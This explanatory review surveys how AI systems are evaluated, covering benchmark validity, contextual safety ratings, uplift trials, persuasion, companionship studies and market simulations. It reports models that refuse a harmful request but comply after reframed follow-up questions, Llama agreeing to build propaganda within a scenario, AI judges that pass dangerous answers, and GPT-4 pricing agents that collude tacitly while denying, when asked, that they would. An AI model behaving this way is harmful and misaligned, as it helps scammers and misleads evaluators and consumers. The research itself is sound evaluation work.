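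Another evaluation lacked external validity, meaning that its result did not hold in a different setting. A widely used hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's validation. Outside researchers then found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients.

Mondal and Bhardwaj do not explain how they chose their cases, and they present all of them as failures. The collection therefore shows that a good score can mislead, but not how often it does. Several cases, including the two above, do not involve generative AI. Some cases are closer to predictions than to observed failures. For instance, Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that AI-written study summaries "plausibly" weaken memory, and cite 2006 and 2011 experiments on learning. The paper also gives the number of cases as 24, 25 and 28 in different places.

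Their proposed remedy is to measure utility, the change in what a person can do as a result of using the system:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

The measured effect of an AI assistant depends heavily on what counts as "before". In an invented example, a junior programmer can complete 5 of 10 standard tasks alone. After six months with an assistant, she can complete 8 with its help and 4 without it. The assistant lets her complete 4 more tasks than she could alone on the same day, but she now completes 1 fewer alone than when she started. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow either comparison, depending on whether the evaluator cares about immediate help or lasting ability. Testing the assistant's code would not measure the gain or the loss. Attributing the loss to the assistant would also require comparing her with similar programmers who did not use it.

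### Adding the user's circumstances

Measuring people's abilities over months is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried to build more context into tests of the model. Kempermann and colleagues told the AI judge about the person who had asked the question, who in one profile was the teenager recovering from anorexia.

The sharp drop in their ratings was for highly vulnerable users. For users with few vulnerabilities, ratings stayed around 5 out of 7 or rose towards 6, so the rating for a generic person was, if anything, too low for them. For users with medium vulnerability, the rating for health advice fell by about a point to 4, while the rating for financial advice barely changed. A single overall safety score would have hidden these differences.

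In that first experiment the models saw only the question, so some ratings were low because of facts that no model could have known. A second experiment added one, three or five facts about the user to the question. To choose them, the researchers asked 100 regular chatbot users per theme what they would be most likely to mention, and ten professionals per theme what mattered most for safe advice. The two groups' top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average for health and 3.75 for finance. With the extra facts, ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating.

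This suggests that the remaining gap arises either because five facts are too few or because the models use them poorly, rather than because users leave out the most relevant facts. People may disclose less in practice than they say they would in a survey.

The method still leaves out a lot of context. Each test is a single question and answer, so it misses what a model might learn from a longer exchange or remember from earlier ones. It also does not show whether anyone would follow the advice. Covering many more kinds of user would take a lot of resources, and Kempermann and colleagues suggest starting with vulnerable people and high-stakes decisions.

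### Following the whole conversation

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper on weaknesses in current safety evaluations. According to the newspaper Business Standard, one of its main points is that a model may refuse a harmful request at first and then comply after several follow-up questions. In one example, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent, but the whole conversation can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people.

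Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it replies inappropriately at any point. This method includes context that a list of fixed prompts leaves out. But a scammer could still spread their questions over several conversations or several companies' chatbots, and a test of one conversation would not detect this.

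Under the rule that one bad reply fails the whole conversation, longer conversations are more likely to fail. A model with a 1% chance of failing at each turn, independently of the others, would fail about 10% of ten-turn conversations and 18% of twenty-turn ones. Evaluators therefore need to know how long the conversations were before comparing two failure rates.

Anthropic also wants developers to count needless refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test of refusal rates, but a person in crisis may need a sympathetic reply and directions to human help.

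Tests of this kind usually rely on AI judges, because people cannot read so many conversations. Anthropic found that such judges may overlook harmful information, prefer long answers, or favour models from the judge's own developer, according to Business Standard. A judge may also pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. Some of these problems could affect Kempermann and colleagues' results, because they used an OpenAI model to grade answers from another OpenAI model and two competitors' models. However, the same pattern appeared for all three. Using an AI model to simulate the user raises another doubt, because real people may behave differently.

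### Linking test scores to the law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists four systemic risks, in the EU's legal sense: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a Systemic Risk Index that sorts existing benchmarks under these four risks. The index scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, and a higher score means safer behaviour. The researchers matched each benchmark to specific harms and each harm to a legal category, and acknowledge that other experts might match them differently.

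Each model first answers the original question. This answer is only a reference, because the model may have seen the question in training. The model then answers four variants, which reword the question, change its tone or framing, or ask the model to reconsider. Finally, it receives the request in an invented work setting, with a job description for the AI, made-up documents and pressure to complete the task. The table shows results for four of the models. The worst-case score uses each item's lowest result across the variants and the work setting.

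| Model | Original question | Variants | Work setting | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.5 | 75.2 | 72.3 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 35.8 |

The work setting lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by about 20 points and raised Claude Sonnet 5's by about 5. A rise could mean that a model behaves better in realistic work, or that the elaborate setting made the test easier to recognise as a test.

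It is hard to add context to a test without adding something else that could affect the result. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused to build a system for producing propaganda against feminist movements when asked without any context. It agreed when a supposed government consultant made the same request and attached notes from a strategy meeting. But the job description in that scenario also said that the AI worked "without external compliance or ethical constraints". The researchers had told the AI model that wrote the scenarios to leave out rules of conduct, but it included this one anyway. Llama's agreement may therefore have had little to do with the consultant or the notes.

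Across the 18 models, worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than average scores. Part of this drop comes from requiring a safe answer under every condition. If a model had a 90% chance of answering safely under each of five conditions, independently, its average score would be 90%, but it would answer safely under all five only 59% of the time. The worst-case score is still more relevant when attackers can keep rephrasing a request until one version works.

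Users of the dashboard can also decide how much a model's general ability should count against it. The formula is

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a measure of general capability and w is a weight between 0 and 1. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 50 gets 80 if w is 0, about 63 if w is 0.5, and 50 if w is 1. The ranking of models can change with the weight, and the benchmarks give no basis for choosing one.

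The rewriting also raises a problem of construct validity. A human rater compared 96 of the rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. The share was only half for manipulation items whose wording or tone had been changed.

The gap between the score and the legal risk is also widest for manipulation. The legal category concerns attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The Index grades a model's replies without testing whether they change what people believe or do. Effects on employment and a general decline in trust in the news have no category of their own. Emmerson and colleagues state that the Index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance, but this may not be obvious to its users. In their survey of 21 people who had explored the dashboard, 20 agreed that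 they understood what the score represents, but only 10 agreed that they understood what it does not represent.

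## Experiments with people: does a model's test score predict what users do?

An AI model can simulate users in a test, but only an experiment with people can show whether real users would behave the same way. These experiments can also measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with what they would otherwise use.

### Letting chance decide who gets the model

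To measure how a model affects what people do, researchers randomly assign some participants to use it and others to a control group without it. The control group shows what participants would have done without the model (the counterfactual). In a large enough trial, the groups will be similar on average in every respect, including ones nobody thought to measure. If they end up differing by more than chance can explain, access to the model is the likely cause. Comparing people who already use chatbots with people who don't would be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may be younger, more anxious or more seriously ill than someone who doesn't, and any of these could explain why the two then act differently.

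This measures the effect of having access to the model, whether or not people use it much. Some participants hardly use it, but researchers usually count them anyway, because leaving them out would mean comparing the most motivated members of one group with everyone in the other.

### A trial of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave the same problems to large language models (LLMs), the kind behind today's chatbots, and to their users. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios about a health problem at home. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant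 conditions.

The experiment randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, most often the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group's result.

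The gap is therefore about 60 percentage points for naming conditions but only about 12 for deciding what to do, which matters more to a patient. The scoring may have widened the first gap, because an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition. This favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

### Where the information was lost

The conversations show two separate losses. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named a relevant condition.

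| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Much of the drop in the second row seems to come from what people told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. Command R+ scored lowest of the models when tested alone and highest when people used it, although the margins of error overlap.

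The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The remaining loss came after the model replied. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

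### Why cheaper tests did not predict it

Developers often cite a model's score on medical exam questions. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 such questions from the MedQA benchmark, all about conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right. An exam question supplies the important facts and a short list of answers, so it doesn't test either of the steps at which participants lost information.

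*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's first, unsorted account and the tidy case in a test the "preformulation gap". The gap may be wider in real life than in this trial, because patients have to notice their symptoms themselves, while participants were given a written description. On the other hand, a patient has more reason to take care over the answer than a participant paid £2.25.

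Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, closer to the human result than the models' score when tested alone, but still far too high. They also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. For naming conditions, the simulated and human scores showed no relationship, although ten scenarios are too few to measure one precisely. The simulated patients behaved too uniformly as well. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right response either in all ten runs or in none.

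The simulated users that Anthropic recommends for safety tests would therefore need checking against real people before anyone used them to estimate how often users are harmed.

The participants used the models between August and October 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but recent tests of models alone do not settle whether they are. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors, particularly in urgent cases. According to the study, its results do not establish that patients can safely use the models unsupervised.

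### Students who outperformed their model

People using a model can do as well as the model does alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 medical students three written cases of joint and immune disease. Students with GPT-4o made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it and 71.6% for the model alone.

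These users had medical training, and the researchers made them enter the complete case and repeat the step if they left anything out. Either difference from the public trial could explain the better result. Requiring the complete case removes one of the losses that Bean and colleagues identified, which suggests that a better form or interface might help the public too. However, the trial was small, and the students with AI worked through each case twice, first without the model and then with it.

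It also shows how a model's error can spread to its users. For one patient, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, 73.5% of the students in the AI group had the right diagnosis before consulting the model. GPT-4o usually suggested a childhood form of arthritis instead. Afterwards, only 52.9% were right and 38.2% had adopted the childhood diagnosis, which only one student had chosen before. Two students resisted the suggestion by asking the model about the age limit for that disease. An average score of 77.5% doesn't show that the model made students worse at one case in three.

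### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are the best-known reason for measuring uplift. Models already outperform experts on some written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models helped beginners with the practical work.

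Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody gave either group instructions or technical help. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the other 76 (6.6%).

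The difference between four people and five is negligible, but so few people succeeded that the trial cannot show that AI has no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At the low success rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

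The researchers then pooled the results from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further, which a count of successes would miss. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

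Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners could not tell when a model was wrong or work out what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

For a risk assessment, the upper end of the interval matters more than the failure to find a significant effect. A developer could reasonably conclude that these models did not make typical beginners several times as likely to succeed at such tasks, but this conclusion does not extend to an unusually capable and persistent group, because the estimate is an average across mostly undergraduate volunteers. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which makes the work easier than it would be for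 someone starting from nothing. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and tools may help more.

### Developers who would not work without AI

Software development matters to AI risk because AI companies use their models to build the next ones, and faster development leaves less time to prepare for the new models. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, so they could compare each developer's work with and without it.

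The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. AI increased that time by 19%, but afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

An earlier trial at Google found the opposite effect. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers a set task and estimated that AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The tools, tasks and workplaces differed, so both results can be right. Becker and colleagues wrote that their result did not show that AI is useless in other settings, or that future models would not speed up the same developers.

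METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. For the ten who had taken part before, AI now appeared to reduce the time tasks took by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

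Random assignment makes the submitted tasks comparable, but it cannot account for tasks that developers never submit. Developers probably left out the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

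This difficulty will grow in other fields as people come to depend on AI, because some of them must give it up for a trial. Surveys avoid the problem, and in a later post METR (2026) calls them a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. The flaw is serious, because if METR had only asked the developers in its first trial, it would have reported a 20% time saving instead of a 19% slowdown.

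### When less help means more harm

In the public medical trial and in the laboratory, people got less out of the models than the models' test scores might suggest. Someone who wants a model's help to build a weapon is less dangerous if they can't use it well. But when the risk is that patients rely on bad advice, the same difficulty makes the model more harmful than its exam score suggests. A health service that offered a chatbot to the public because of its exam score would be relying on a test that omits the most likely failures.

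Persuasion is different again, because people don't need any skill at using a model for it to change their minds. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

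Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000, shifted agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. The AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers let the debaters study and practise against the models that had beaten them, the gap narrowed but did not close.

The models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the models write at a debater's speed and length. A developer's decision about the length and speed of replies can therefore change how persuasive a model is. Longer replies seem to persuade more because they contain more factual claims. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A test of a model's truthfulness would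 therefore be a poor guide to how well it persuades.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The immediate result therefore overstates the lasting effect of one conversation, though the experiments do not show whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

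The setting also favoured persuasion. Participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes discussing policy, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. They also tested persuasion between strangers, so the results may not apply to persuasion by friends or doctors whom people already trust.

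### Several weeks with a chatbot

Some possible harms build up through use, so researchers have to follow people for longer. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

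By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change, because it had no comparison group without a chatbot. The season or holidays might explain both.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. Participants chose how long to talk, so this correlation doesn't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people talked for longer.

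The comparison between voice and text is stronger, but it depends on adjusting for usage. At equal usage, people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text. However, people assigned to a voice also chose to talk for longer. Adjusting for something that the assignment changed can make the groups differ in other ways, which weakens the benefit of random assignment.

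In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of one model to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation, and the researchers questioned them again a month later.

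In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people became sadder when their conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. A short test would have missed this growing attachment. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological and social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings after brief conversations, which developers often use to train models, overstate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

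Comparing AI use with another activity can change how researchers interpret such results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games. According to a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and a follow-up four weeks after it ended found that the word games were more habit-forming. Without the word games, researchers might have taken any continued use of Replika as a sign of addiction.

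### Slow, rare and shared effects

Even a month is short for a relationship or a habit. Researchers can follow people for longer, but many drop out, and researchers can hardly forbid a control group to use chatbots for years. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, about a year apart. Only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. The study found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, but the researchers had not assigned people to use the service, so other differences between users could explain some or all of the link.

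Most trials can't recruit nearly enough people to detect rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. In a trial of 1,000 users, there is about a 90% chance that nobody would be seriously harmed, yet among ten million users there would be about 1,000 cases. Researchers also have an ethical duty to try to prevent the harms they want to count, which makes the problem worse. For this reason, Bean and colleagues used invented patients, and Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout.

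Trials also miss effects that reach the control group. Suppose 200 people apply for 50 interviews, and a trial gives half of them an AI model that improves their application letters. The group with AI might get 35 interviews and the others 15, which looks like a large benefit. But the trial would have measured an advantage over other applicants, which would disappear if all 200 had the model, because there would still be only 50 interviews.

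Comparing two groups within one society cannot reveal a change that affects both equally. This is a problem for measuring persuasion if every campaign uses AI, and for measuring trust in the news if synthetic articles make everyone more suspicious, including people who never use a chatbot. Researchers can sometimes assign whole schools or companies to each group instead of individuals, which captures effects that stay within a school or company. They cannot do this for effects on employment or elections that spread across a country.

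## Simulations and forecasts: studying effects before they happen

To study effects that have not happened yet, which trials with a control group cannot measure, researchers can build an artificial market or society, fill it with AI agents (programs that act with little supervision) and vary one thing at a time. They can also ask people for predictions.

### How pricing programs learn not to undercut each other

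Competition authorities mostly target firms that agree to keep prices high. But firms can also keep prices high without an agreement, if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion, and many think people find it very hard to achieve. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would learn to collude this way on their own.

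Two programs each set the price of one firm's product in a simulated market. They knew nothing about the market beforehand and could not send each other messages. They used Q-learning, a form of trial and error that works like this:

1. The program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, meaning the two prices that the firms charged last time, and each column is one of 15 prices it could charge now. This makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells.
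2. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation.
3. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks a price at random, often at first and then less and less.
4. It then sees its profit and the new situation, and adjusts the cell it used.

The adjustment follows the formula

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

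The parameter α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives the future. The main experiment used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95.

The last term makes tacit collusion possible. In an invented example, both firms charge a high price and each earns 0.30 per period. If this continues, the estimate settles at 6.0, because 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 6.0. Undercutting the rival might bring in 0.36 for one period. But if the rival has learned to answer a low price with a low price, the new situation might be worth only 5.7, and 0.36 + 0.95 × 5.7 is about 5.8, so the program learns to keep its price high. If δ were 0, it would compare only 0.36 with 0.30, and would cut its price.

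Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0% is what firms would make by competing in a single period and 100% is what they would make as a joint monopoly. Over 1,000 sessions, the programs averaged 85%. The average was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other cut its own price in response, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money overall. When the researchers removed the conditions for retaliation, by giving the programs no memory of past prices or having them put little weight on future profits, the programs priced almost competitively.

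The main weakness is that the programs were slow to settle down. At typical settings they took about 850,000 periods, or eight years if a period lasted five minutes, although prices began to rise much earlier. The market was also very simple, and both firms used the same kind of program.

Testing one program alone would have revealed little of this, because the high prices depended on the pair. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities who suspect collusion could obtain firms' pricing programs and test them in a simulation of the industry, which they could never do with human managers.

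### Language models get there in 300 periods

Language models do not need such training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 run each firm in almost the same simulated market, for 300 periods per run. In each period, the model received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also a machine.

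Prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the instructions affected how far above. One version included a repeated instruction not to undermine profitability, and another included a reminder that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. The first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

To find out why, the researchers searched the models' notes and found a wish to avoid price wars in many of them. A model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does, so the researchers ran an experiment that would be impossible with people. They reset a run to an earlier point, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the run continue. The model then charged substantially more, so the concern about price wars was at least part of the cause.

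Intuition poorly predicted which instructions would help. When Fish and colleagues added a statement to the second version that earlier profit is better than later profit, average prices hardly changed (1.685 compared with 1.689), and the notes mentioned price wars more often. Economic theory would have predicted lower prices, because firms that care less about the future should compete harder.

Asking the model would not have revealed the risk either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not, so it would have passed a safety test made up of such questions.

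The effect is smaller with newer models, but it persists. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. On Calvano and colleagues' profit scale, the result was about 43%, half of what the Q-learning programs achieved.

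There is also reason to expect less collusion in practice. When one firm used the cautious instructions and the other used the version that mentioned undercutting, the second firm earned more. A firm that experiments with its instructions might therefore move towards the more competitive ones, at least until its rival does the same.

However, the experiment allowed communication only through prices. According to Fish and colleagues, the company Andon Labs found in 2026 that models with other ways to communicate used them to collude. Firms may also coordinate on things other than prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which language-model firms that sold several goods divided the markets between them, again without communicating directly.

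The evidence from real markets is more limited. Fish and colleagues cite Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), who found that firms' mark-ups grew faster after they adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could software that is simply better at estimating what customers will pay.

### A marketplace of 400 agents

Pricing experiments usually involve two firms. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a larger market, with up to 100 AI agents shopping for customers and 300 selling for businesses. If a customer wanted a particular dish from a Mexican restaurant with live music, for example, the customer's agent had to search for restaurants, ask them questions, compare their offers and pay.

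The researchers scored each purchase as

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value was twice the average price of the items. If a meal cost $12 on average, an agent that paid $10 for the right one scored 14, while an agent that paid $10 at a restaurant without the required live music scored −10.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, some models came close to the highest possible total benefit. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse again when they got more search results. Going from three results to 100 lowered the total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

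The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. In a real market, this bias could push restaurants to invest in quick replies instead of better food, and individual customers would have little reason to notice. The simulation did not test whether this would happen, because the restaurants could not change their menus or go out of business.

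Bansal and colleagues used only invented customers, menus and prices, and they think the harm from extra search results may come partly from their marketplace design. They therefore found a weakness that designers of real marketplaces should check for, but their experiment can't be used to estimate how much real shoppers would lose.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

When many employers screen applicants with one model, they can all reject the same people, as in the earlier example of three employers. Whether using different models would solve this depends on how often those models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured that frequency in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

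One study compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models guessing at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the second, which had 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

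Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Employers that each pick the best available model may therefore end up with less variety than one would expect from the number of brands.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring, using 20 models and real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview (0.75²⁰). If all 20 had used one model for the same job, 75% would have got none. With different models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so their rejections were not necessarily all unfair.

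The results so far support the worry about monoculture, but they changed when the researchers limited each firm to one hire and each person to one job. Applicants who found work then got jobs they liked better, on average, when all firms used the same model. The same few people received most of the first offers, chose their favourites and left the remaining jobs for others. Firms hired the best candidates when they used the newest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed the drawback that their errors were more alike than those of a random selection of models.

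This simulation is more realistic than the marketplace one because it used real CVs, some of which people had rated. But no real employer made the decisions, and the researchers assigned the applicants' preferences at random.

The measurement of shared errors is useful even without the simulated market. It needed no new tests, because leaderboards already record many models' answers to the same questions. Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard operators to track how much the models' errors overlap. Comparing ordinary evaluation results across models can therefore provide some evidence of a risk that comes from many people using AI at once. Shared errors also affect evaluations that use an AI judge. The judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

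### Why a lifelike society may be wrong

In the pricing and shopping experiments, only the market is artificial. The AI agents' behaviour is real, because a firm could put the same model in charge of its prices. Other simulations use AI agents to represent people, for instance to study how a population would respond to a new tax or a flood of false news. These simulations need much stronger evidence, because both the society and its members are artificial.

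Suppose a researcher simulates a town of 1,000 language-model residents who gossip, work and argue about politics. After someone starts a rumour, the town splits into two hostile camps. There are several reasons why we might learn little about real towns from this result, even though it looks plausible.

The simulation may produce a realistic result for the wrong reason. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which Q-learning firms also kept prices high. They did so even when they had no memory and could not have retaliated, so their high prices may have come from poor learning instead of collusion, even though the prices alone matched what the theory of collusion predicts. The equivalent check in the simulated town would be to remove the supposed cause, say by stopping residents from choosing whom they talk to, and see whether the town still splits.

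The residents may also be too similar to one another. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that on creative tasks, responses from different language models resemble each other much more than responses from different people do. The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' medical trial were also too similar. A population without stubborn, confused or unusual members may spread a rumour much faster than a real one would, or not spread it at all.

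Language models are also trained on a great deal of writing about how societies behave. Fish and colleagues point out that their pricing agents may have picked up ideas from published papers on competition law. This hardly matters for a study of pricing agents, since a real firm's agent would have been trained on the same papers. But a simulated town may split into camps because the models that play its residents were trained on descriptions of towns splitting.

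A convincing check would compare the simulation with a real event that the model could not have read about. The researcher would fix the simulation's settings beforehand, run it up to, say, a change in a city's bus fares, and compare the predicted effect on travel with the actual one. The comparison should include how much people differed, as well as the average. Even then, success with bus fares would be weak evidence that the simulation could predict how people react to false news.

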